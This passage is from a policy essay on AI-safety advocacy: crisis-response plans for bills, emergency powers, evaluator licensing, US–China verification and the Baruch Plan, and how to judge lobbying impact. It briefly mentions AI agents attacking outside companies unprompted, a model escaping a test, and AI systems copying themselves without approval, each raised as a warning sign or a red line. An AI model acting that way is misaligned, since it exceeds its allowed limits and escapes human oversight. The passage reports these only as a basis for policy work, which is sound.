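0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 18 units,

which is barely better than having only the medium text. The figures are invented, but they are a reason to write the weak version and keep it back until the others have clearly failed. Zvi Mowshowitz had the same worry about Anthropic's draft bill.

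gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive scrutiny, and wants the relevant staff to see them well before a crisis. A short text still needs the boring parts. Someone has to check which agency has the staff to carry it out, how it fits with the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and what it would cost.

### Sponsors and staff

Each version of the bill needs named sponsors, ideally from both parties, who have read it and agreed to introduce it. At least one should sit on the committee that would handle it.

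Legislators' staff often write their bills. ethanelasky advises people with technical knowledge to ask a legislator's office for the aide who covers technology, mention whether they live in the district, and bring a memo of half a page to three pages. The process takes several hours, including reading the bills. Offices working on AI safety bills are especially keen to meet current and former employees of AI companies. gabsherm thinks relationships built over several years matter most in a crisis, so an advocate who first writes to an office that week will probably wait behind people the staff already know.

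Such a list goes out of date quickly. A new Congress meets in January 2027, and many aides will change jobs. Lieu and others have proposed a special committee on AI. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, argues for one with members from both chambers to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. If Congress creates one, its staff will be among the first people to get to know.

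### Agreeing on signs of danger

To meet Elmore's conditions, advocates need to tell officials what an event would mean before it happens, so that they recognise it and know what to do next. A briefing note could say that if an AI agent attacks an outside company without anyone telling it to, its developer has lost control of it, and better security elsewhere won't fix that. The note could then recommend suspending the agent until independent testers understand why it attacked.

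Elmore herself distrusts lists of specific signs because she thinks AI could go wrong in too many ways to predict, and that people who learn one scenario may take it for the whole danger. She prefers to teach a general outlook, with a pause as the default response to anything alarming. But officials can't easily act on an outlook, and the dispute over the Anthropic experiment shows that experts can disagree about an event when they haven't written down what would count as a warning sign. A list of five or six signs, with a sentence saying that other events could be just as serious, gets most of the benefit of both approaches.

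Getting several organisations and some independent scientists to sign the list would help keep them from spending the first week of a crisis disagreeing in public. They should also agree on what wouldn't count as a warning, because an advocate who treats every chatbot scandal as one will have little credibility left when a real warning comes.

### The first 72 hours

In the first days of a crisis, people will know very little. Even under the state transparency laws, a developer's report may take days to arrive, and it will be confidential. As in Elmore's hospital example, the first explanations may also be wrong. A plan for these three days could look like this:

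| Hours | What to do |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Two named people find out what the company, the testing institutes and independent experts know. Nobody else speaks for the group. |
| 6–24 | Send known staff one page: what has happened, what is uncertain, which agreed sign it matches, and one request. |
| 24–48 | Choose a version of the bill and ask the sponsors to introduce it. Offer them two experts who can take calls. |
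| 48–72 | Ask a committee for a hearing, get constituents to phone their members, and correct anything in the first memo that was wrong. |

The plan should include the option of not acting. If it's still unclear after a day whether AI caused an incident, it's better to ask for an investigation than for a law, because opponents will remember a false claim for longer than the incident. A team can rehearse the plan in an afternoon with an invented incident, and will probably find that many of its contact details are out of date.

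Some of the best opportunities to pass laws come some time after a crisis. According to Solender, the two US parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. He points to three large laws, on infrastructure, computer chips and guns, that followed the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. None of the three would do much to stop another pandemic, so advocates have to keep the original problem in front of legislators once they are willing to pass laws.

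### Checking for powers that outlast the crisis

A civil liberties lawyer should read each version of the emergency text before any crisis and consider how an official could abuse it, because the people who write such text tend to imagine a well-meaning official using it. The lawyer should ask whether a clause that lets a minister order a dangerous model off the internet would also let a later minister remove a model that criticises the government, and whether an agency that can demand a company's records could read users' conversations. The lawyer should also check that a court can review each decision quickly, and that definitions are too narrow to be put to a new use years later, as the American government did with the phrase "any tangible things".

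Expiry dates alone offer limited protection. The PATRIOT Act set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent. The section used to collect phone records kept an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times while most of the public did not know how the government was using it. An expiry date works better if the law also requires a public report, a few months before the renewal vote, on how often officials used each power and for what.

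Limits on executive power can win votes for an AI bill, though advocates of strict AI laws may feel that they weaken it. Thune objected to Cantwell's proposal because it gave the executive too much power.

### Who may evaluate a model

A clause that looks like a technicality can also defeat the purpose of a law. Some drafters want the US government to license independent organisations to evaluate AI models. ethanelasky heard from people involved in writing one bill that the draft conditions for a licence might include the following:

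- The evaluator must be a for-profit company.
- It can't hire anyone who has recently left a frontier developer, even someone who owns no shares in it.
- It can't take money from funders with ties to an AI company.

The second and third conditions are meant to keep evaluators independent, which is reasonable, but the three together could exclude many of the people who know most about testing these models. METR would fail the first because it is a nonprofit. The third might exclude any group that takes money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor invested early in Anthropic. A company could then hire a less experienced evaluator with a government licence and say it had complied with the law. Even a voluntary scheme could have this effect. As ethanelasky describes them, none of the conditions would stop a company from choosing its own evaluator, which is probably a bigger threat to independence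 than a former employee without shares.

This is one person's account of private conversations, and the drafts may have changed or never contained these words. The problem is still worth checking for, and an advocate could do so by applying the conditions one at a time to a list of ten real evaluators and seeing who is left. If the conditions exclude the best ones, requiring disclosure of funding and barring people from evaluating a former employer would deal with most of the conflicts of interest and keep the expertise. The accord makes this check more urgent, because the six companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, and legislators may well write the eventual law around whichever firms already have the job.

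## Engaging rival states and international bodies early

The British government objected to a kill switch on the grounds that people could still get a blocked model elsewhere. That objection applies to some degree to most national laws on AGI. American and Chinese companies train nearly all the most capable models, so a lasting limit would need both governments to cooperate, and each sees the other as a rival.

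### How advice to one government affects the other

Chinese officials can read what an adviser tells Congress. If the adviser persuades the US government to guard its AI laboratories more closely for safety reasons, Chinese officials may conclude that the US is starting a military project and speed up their own work.

A simple game shows what an adviser can change. Each government either holds back on dangerous AI or races. If both hold back, each gets 10 units, and if both race, each gets 4. A government that races alone gets 7, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

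10*q* > 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or *q* > 4/7 ≈ 57%.

Two governments will therefore race, even if both would prefer a joint slowdown, when each seriously doubts that the other will hold back. If officials come to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, so that racing alone is worth 12 to them, holding back becomes the worse choice however much they trust the rival.

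These numbers are invented, but they show why it is risky to get a government's attention by warning that a rival is ahead, as Szilard did. Warning that nobody might be able to control superintelligence has the opposite effect, because it makes winning the race look less valuable. An adviser can also give that warning to both governments without contradiction.

### The plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and for a few months its official policy was to give them up under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

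That January, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, decided that inspections alone could never be enough. They proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants among several countries so no country would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that their report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

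President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch opened by telling the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made the proposal tougher, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March | Baruch Plan, 14 June | Gromyko Plan, 19 June |
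|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | The UN authority owns and mines it | Private firms mine and refine it | No international ownership |
| Early steps | Countries share information in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end | Near the end | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | None that is automatic | Swift, with no Security Council veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

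In December the commission backed the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had enough problems that it would have failed even without one or two of them. The order of the steps was a serious problem, because the survey would have shown the United States where Soviet uranium and laboratories were before it gave up anything, and it could then have walked away. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to fear an arms race. By the middle of 1946, both sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda.

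Baruch spent much of his effort on abolishing the veto. Critics pointed out at the time that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. But Baruch had oversold the issue at home and couldn't easily back down.

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in how far the idea got. A frightening technology can lead governments to adopt a radical proposal as official policy, and even people who care mainly about national power may support it. That support can disappear once the proposal requires sacrifices. Scientists had real influence, but they spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home, which left them less time for the international plan. Better organisation would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have, such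 as a more accommodating Soviet leader or two sides of roughly equal strength.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments owned, the leading AI models belong to companies. People in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but AI has produced no comparable disaster. A country that can already destroy any attacker gains little from more bombs, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought uranium was easier to control without disrupting the economy than AI, which ordinary businesses use.

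Two of the differences they listed in 2021 have since become smaller. They described AI research as much more open than nuclear research, but the leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. They also thought that today's great powers were less bitterly opposed than those of 1946, which is harder to believe now that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. American confidence also resembles that of 1946, when officials were wrong about how long their nuclear lead would last. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in making chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials who expect a long lead have less reason to bargain.

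In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan* soon afterwards because the study's sponsors hoped lessons from the plan's failure would help in the next round of talks. By then, satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without sending in inspectors. This eased the conflict between openness and security, which is a good reason to work on verification before anyone is ready to sign an agreement.

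### Channels that are already open

Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Separately, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of dialogue since October 2019 and produced three reports on AI terminology, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

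Participants in unofficial talks can explore an idea before any official has to defend it, but they can't commit their governments to anything. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that research ties survived when official cooperation on AI collapsed, and that these ties help prepare policy but don't replace it. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial groups had been discussing military AI for five years by then, but that doesn't prove the leaders got the idea from them.

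Official US-China talks on AI moved quickly in autumn 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold regular talks, with the next due by November. They also agreed on a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover how to test models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

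This goes further than the 2024 nuclear agreement and resembles the proposal in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) to build on that agreement with talks about other military uses. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work. The US also tightened its chip restrictions the same week. At the summit, President Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

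The United Nations has created two bodies that include almost everyone else. One is a 40-person scientific panel, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and led by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations (2026). The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In a preliminary report in July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings.

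The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and is due to meet next in New York in May 2027. Few of the written submissions to it discussed extinction. Fudan University describes the two bodies as complementary because the panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue lets all 193 member states discuss it. Neither can bind a government or a company. They are probably most useful to an advocate because an official in Nairobi or Jakarta can cite the panel's findings without relying on an American company.

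The summits have produced less with each change of host. Bletchley led to an international report on AI safety, which Bengio also chaired. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for dealing with severe risks. The Paris summit focused more on investment, and the Delhi summit in February 2026 was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI.

The Seoul summit also began a network of national AI institutes, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Staff from the institutes have tested the same models together and compared their methods, which is useful because two institutes can get different results from one model just by setting up the test differently. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. China has never been a member, so any exchange of test results with Beijing has to go through other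 channels.

### What can be ready before an agreement

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital. Several kinds of preparation fit this approach because each country can start them domestically.

**Verification.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the US and China would limit the size of training runs. Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what the chips were being used for.

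In the game above, a government that holds back alone gets nothing, because it learns too late that its rival has cheated. Suppose verification gives it enough warning to catch up, so that it gets 3. Holding back is then better when

10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) > 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or *q* > 25%.

The two sides need far less trust than the original 57%. In practice the warning has to be very good. Suppose the world has 20 million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, and inspectors can account for 98.5% of them. The other 300,000, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in

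10²⁶ / (300,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 830,000 seconds,

or about ten days. That assumes somebody could gather them in one place, with enough electricity for a city, and nobody would notice. Inspectors would therefore need to look for large power supplies as well as count chips. As with the thresholds in state laws, the task gets harder each year as training becomes more efficient.

Countries can practise inspections before they have a treaty. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked out how to check that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning its design. In one exercise Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power and British experts played the inspectors. Two friendly governments could run a similar exercise at a data centre to find out whether inspectors can tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use without seeing a company's secrets.

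**Shared definitions.** The White House calls its new talks with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China's State Council calls them the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This difference matters less than a disagreement about what counts as an incident. For example, officials could reasonably disagree about whether to report a model that escaped a test but did no damage. Experts from each country could quickly find where they differ by separately sorting ten invented cases into "report" and "don't report".

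Sharing definitions and tests also risks revealing dangerous information. In August 1945 the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project, partly to show scientists what they could safely discuss. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the reactors, but the second left it out. Soviet officials compared the two and noticed the omission. A detailed test for whether a model can help build a weapon could likewise reveal how to build one, so the two sides should begin with methods that reveal little.

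**Crisis contacts.** In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to phone his counterpart in Beijing, who declined the call. Messages on the new incident channel could also go unanswered. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two countries to make a habit of talking before a crisis. A monthly test message, with named people on each side who have to reply within an hour, would be an easy way to start.

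### Why Plan A needs a deal by 2029

The most ambitious use of such preparation is Plan A, the strategy in *AI 2040*. AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence by ten years, because it would otherwise arrive the following year. Neither country can secure the delay alone, because its rival could continue and build superintelligence first.

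The agreement is meant to be "trustless", so that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), it would track 98.5% of AI chips and let each country see what the other does with them. AI would still advance rapidly in the early 2030s, then pause at about the level of a human genius while researchers worked on alignment. The plan assumes it would take about ten years for people to build computing power that inspectors can't track. In Buteau's summary, the plan's central claim is that a "compute treaty" is needed in place of companies' voluntary promises.

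The verification technology would take one to two years to develop, so engineers would need to start in 2027 or 2028 to have it ready for 2029. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so one administration would probably have to pay for the preparation and the next would sign the deal.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. He reports that the scenario's writers give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and think an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the first figure covers only reaching a deal, the chance of reaching one that also avoids both outcomes for ten years is roughly 2 to 8% (0.03 × 0.52 to 0.15 × 0.52). A commenter on the project's announcement adds that most politicians see AI and China as separate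 subjects, and that the US government might take over the AI companies before negotiating with anyone.

Others object to chip tracking as surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to critics who called it a "global panopticon", and argues that technology people tend to see ordinary regulation as world dictatorship. That may be fair to the critics, but Beijing probably has a different concern. Washington could use a chip register to enforce its export controls even without a deal, which makes the register easier to justify in the US but would give the Chinese government good reason to see it as a weapon. An advocate who wants the register to support a later agreement should ask for a design that Chinese engineers can inspect, and for the same rules to apply to American data centres.

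### States without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate. Britain comes close, because Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns DeepMind. Advocates disagree about how much these governments can do.

The optimistic case is that smaller powers can bring rivals together and put pressure on them. Ireland, which never had nuclear weapons, proposed in 1958 that the UN act to stop their spread, and this led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later. In 2025 Singapore hosted researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. In Britain,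 the parliamentarians who support Alex Sobel's bill want the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

The Irish case offers limited encouragement because Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. When the great powers don't want a treaty, smaller countries can sign it without them. Canada led the talks that produced a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still did a lot of good because many of the countries that signed had been using mines. A ban on superintelligence would do much less good if only countries unable to build it signed.

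Dependence on foreign AI also weakens these governments. Researchers at Oxford have pointed out that Britain relies on foreign models. A minister who threatens to shut out an American company has to consider the hospitals and banks that use its products. The company can also choose to withhold its products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some new models out of the EU because it thought the rules there were too unpredictable.

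A few states have much more leverage because of what their companies make. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. So far the Dutch and Taiwanese governments have mostly used this leverage in line with American policy. The Netherlands, for example, restricted sales of chip-making machines to China in 2023 after pressure from the US government. Restricting sales that American companies depend on would take far more political courage.

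Many governments also doubt that the problem is theirs. Dean Ball reported from the Delhi summit that people there saw AGI as an American idea. This is one person's impression, and Ball favours light regulation, but it fits the summit's emphasis on access and development. An adviser in Delhi will probably be more persuasive if they describe what AI agents did to outside companies in the summer of 2026 and ask what would happen if one attacked the national payment system. The UN panel's report is also a better document to leave with officials than a forecast written in San Francisco.

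The most useful requests for an adviser to make differ by country. The Netherlands could discuss with other suppliers what would make them stop selling chip-making equipment. Singapore could host the exercise in sorting incidents, since officials from both rivals already visit. Canada or Norway could offer a data centre for a verification trial. The trial would not need Beijing's permission, but if an American company owned the chips, it might need permission from Washington, or at least from the company.

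## Judging whether the engagement worked

Suppose a trial inspection at a Norwegian data centre goes well, and three years later the American and Chinese governments agree to inspect each other's data centres. The advocates who proposed the trial would probably claim some credit. They might deserve it, or the negotiators might never have heard of the trial. Anyone deciding whether to fund more of this work needs to know which is more likely, and they can't tell from the agreement alone.

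### Why credit is hard to assign

Attribution means working out how much of a policy outcome a given effort caused. It is hard in AI policy because big decisions are rare, several groups usually push for each one, and an election or an incident can affect the outcome more than any of those groups.

Credit is hard to divide even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose three groups ask a minister to fund a testing institute, and she does. If any one of them would have persuaded her, she would have funded it even if one group had stayed out, so their separate contributions add up to 0%. If she needed to hear from all three, the institute wouldn't exist if any one of them had stayed out, so their contributions add up to 300%. Economists sometimes use the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. It gives each group a third in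 both cases. That is a fair way to share praise, but a funder needs to know what would happen without the next grant, and in the first case the institute would get its money anyway.

Outcomes also carry little information one at a time. Suppose a good campaign raises the chance that a bill passes within two years from 20% to 30%, which would be an impressive effect. Someone who thinks the campaign is equally likely to be good or useless then sees the bill fail. Their confidence that it was good should fall from 50% only to

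0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 47%.

If the bill passes, their confidence should rise to 60%. A researcher would need about 300 bills with such a campaign and 300 similar bills without one to detect an effect of that size reliably from outcomes alone, and nobody will ever have that many AI bills to compare.

### What happened to 98 issues

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence on how often lobbying succeeds. Earlier research had mostly looked at famous fights or bills that reached a vote, which left out the many efforts that go nowhere. To get a random sample of what lobbyists work on, Baumgartner and colleagues drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The answers ranged from trade with China to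 what social workers could charge for treating patients in nursing homes.

This gave them 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years. They grouped the 2,221 main advocates into 214 "sides", each made up of people who wanted the same result, whether or not they worked together. About 40% of the advocates were government officials.

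| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

Most efforts to change policy failed, but when policy changed, the change was usually large. Resources were a poor predictor of who won. On issues where researchers could compare the two sides, the one that spent more on lobbying got its way 52% of the time, and the one that gave more to election campaigns 47% of the time. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

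Money may still matter. Rich and poor groups often joined the same side, and well-funded campaigns tended to attract well-funded opponents. Existing policy may also favour whoever won earlier fights. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a side with far more resources than its opponents. Change happened on 5 of the 12 issues where the richer side wanted it, and the richer side succeeded on 6 of the 7 where it wanted to keep things as they were.

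The president's position mattered more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimate that a typical side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting some change within two years, but only 6% if the administration defended existing policy. This is discouraging for teams seeking binding federal rules on AI under President Trump, and a good reason not to judge them by whether their bill passed.

A team can do almost everything right and still fail, so an evaluator who looks only at the result may mark down good work. In 1999 phone companies and consumer groups set out to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed them and nobody organised against them. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with only two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and lawmakers dropped the idea.

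Four years may be too short to judge by. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, notes that more issues had changed after four years than after two, and suggests that the success rate might have passed half if the researchers had tracked the issues for longer. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the winners are still winning.

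Researchers also disagree about what the weak link between lobbying money and policy outcomes means. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that the positions of the most established interest groups influence which policies governments adopt. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that both findings can be true, because spending on opposing sides may cancel out while a few entrenched groups still get the policies they want. For AI, that would mean watching what a handful of companies want more closely than how much everyone spends.

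### Measures a team can use

Since laws pass too rarely to learn from, a team has to collect other evidence as it works. The easiest to collect is a prediction written before the work begins. A team might write that by June 2027 at least one Republican and one Democrat on the Senate commerce committee will sponsor a bill on reporting near misses, with a 35% chance if the team does its work and 20% if it doesn't. The second figure matters most because it keeps the team from later claiming credit for something it had expected anyway. People tend to overrate their own influence, so an outsider should supply that figure. If a team makes 20 predictions at 30% each, about six should come true. If 15 do, the team probably chose outcomes that were too easy.

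Intermediate signs show progress between laws, and the best ones require effort or sacrifice from the official. Asking for draft wording shows more commitment than asking for a second meeting, and giving up another priority to save a bill shows more than sponsoring it. A team that reports only the number of meetings gives itself a reason to hold pointless ones. A grantmaker raised this worry with Jason Green-Lowe, whose series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) recounts his time running the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress. Green-Lowe replied that funders can score the quality of meetings too. Food inspectors publish their checklists, and the easiest way for a restaurant to pass is still to clean the kitchen. He is right about measures that are easiest to meet by doing the work properly, but the quality of a meeting is much harder to inspect than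 the cleanliness of a kitchen.

A comparison group comes closest to showing what would have happened anyway. A team that plans to brief 60 legislators' offices can pick 30 at random to brief in spring, compare the two groups in summer, and brief the other 30 in autumn. But if six offices in the first group have acted and three in the second, chance could easily explain the difference. Legislators also influence their colleagues, as Zelizer's experiment with officemates showed, so the first group may pass the message to the second, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. The method can't be used for work with a single minister.

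Officials can sometimes explain why they acted. An interviewer from outside the team should ask where a clause came from before mentioning the team's name, and should ask several people in different roles. The interviewer should also ask whether the team did any damage, for instance by annoying staff or making another group's work harder. The answers can still mislead, because officials are polite, they forget, and some prefer to present an idea as their own. Confidentiality can also prevent outsiders from checking a team's claims. CAIP said that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their bills, but it wouldn't name them because that would breach Washington's norms.

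Reused text is stronger evidence of influence. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025), former CAIP employee Tristan Williams reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr. sent AI companies a letter whose language echoed a questionnaire CAIP had given to candidates. An evaluator can compare dated drafts to see which wording came first. But two documents may share an older source, and an official may borrow an idea without reusing any of its wording. Reused text also doesn't mean the policy changed. None of the three bills CAIP edited became law in that Congress.

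### How general-purpose AI got into the EU's AI Act

Advocates often cite the EU's rules on general-purpose models as a success for early engagement. The order of events supports part of the claim.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, which regulates AI by its intended use and has no rules for general-purpose systems |
| August 2021 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asks the Commission to cover them |
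| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing talks among the member states, circulates a draft that largely exempts them |
| May 2022 | France, now in the chair, proposes duties for their developers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The member states agree a position that covers general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses and leaves the details for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on the makers of "foundation models" |
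| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for such models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful |

The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the wider scope from the start, and people in the field often give it and other civil society groups much of the credit. The release of ChatGPT can't have prompted the French draft, which came six months earlier. The member states had also settled their text before the release, although ministers formally adopted it six days afterwards, so somebody had already persuaded officials to take the subject seriously when few politicians had heard of it.

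It is less clear who that was. The first draft to cover general-purpose systems exempted most of them, so raising the subject early may have helped companies get an exemption. Small European firms had their own reason to want duties placed on the big developers, since the small firms would otherwise have to answer for models they hadn't built. The December 2022 position was also weak, because a developer could escape its duties by stating in the instructions that nobody should use the system for anything high-risk.

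ChatGPT changed what politicians were willing to do. Members of Parliament could try the technology themselves, and their text put duties on the model as well as its uses. The release also widened the coalition. In April 2023 more than 50 experts and organisations, many of them concerned with present harms such as discrimination, called for general-purpose AI to stay in the Act. But the release brought out new opponents too. France had proposed duties in 2022 but resisted binding ones in 2023, after the French start-up Mistral, which had a former digital minister among its advisers, began building general-purpose models.

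Civil society probably deserves some credit for getting the subject into the text in 2022, and much less for how strict the final rules were. If there was an 80% chance that Parliament would have added general-purpose models after ChatGPT even without the earlier campaign, the campaign raised that chance by at most 20 percentage points. The 80% is a guess, which an evaluator could improve by comparing the Institute's 2021 submission with the French draft and asking the officials who wrote that draft what they had read. The early work may also have saved time, because negotiators in 2023 already had definitions to argue over.

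### Researchers, advocates and the money

Green-Lowe thinks the field pays too many people to study AI policy and too few to promote it. In 2025 he searched websites and LinkedIn profiles for people working on American AI governance, sorted them by job title, and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. Segerie cites the resulting ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate, which Green-Lowe calls backwards. Segerie would prefer about one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher.

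The count is rough. Green-Lowe left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to one. He kept the list of names private, so few people can check how he classified them. Williams thinks five to one is more realistic. These figures predate the heavy spending on the 2026 elections.

Green-Lowe's main argument is that research has value only in proportion to the number of people who use it to change minds. He compares it to building houses, where one surveyor helps a crew of 1,000 carpenters a great deal, but a crew of two should both pick up hammers. The argument holds if only advocates use the research, but officials also read policy research, and his count excludes government employees. Analysts at CSET studied chip-making equipment, and one of them took that knowledge into the White House without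 a lobbyist's help. Some problems also need more research before anyone promotes a solution. The compute thresholds in state laws became outdated, and more advocates would only have spread them to more states.

He is more convincing when he criticizes the kind of research being done, much of which, he says, doesn't discuss any particular law. An aide with perhaps half an hour a year for AI can't turn a general paper into a clause in a bill. Moving some researchers into drafting legislation might help more than replacing them with lobbyists.

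Funders are cautious partly because advocacy can cause a backlash or lock in a bad law, whereas a useless paper mostly wastes money. Some also worry that a weak group will use up officials' patience. American tax law is another obstacle, because donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't easily fund them. Williams estimates that advocacy gets roughly 2.5% of spending on AI safety, or about $20 million a year, though he wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1% to 15%. He accepts that the risks justify a higher bar for advocacy than for research, but thinks funders have set it too high, since AI is becoming partisan whether or not they fund advocacy.

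### The Center for AI Policy

These arguments had consequences for CAIP. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced models and to create an office that could block unsafe ones. In about two years, with at most ten full-time staff, it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, published a full draft law and endorsed about a dozen bills. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

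Green-Lowe published the rejections he had received. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes", and concluded that its impact fell short of an especially high standard for lobbying groups. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote that it had more promising options. Neither gave scores or benchmarks. Green-Lowe had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants could see how many points each result would earn. He wanted to know how many bills CAIP should have edited for $2 million. If funders had told him in 2023 what results they expected, he wrote, he might have changed the group's work or turned down the job.

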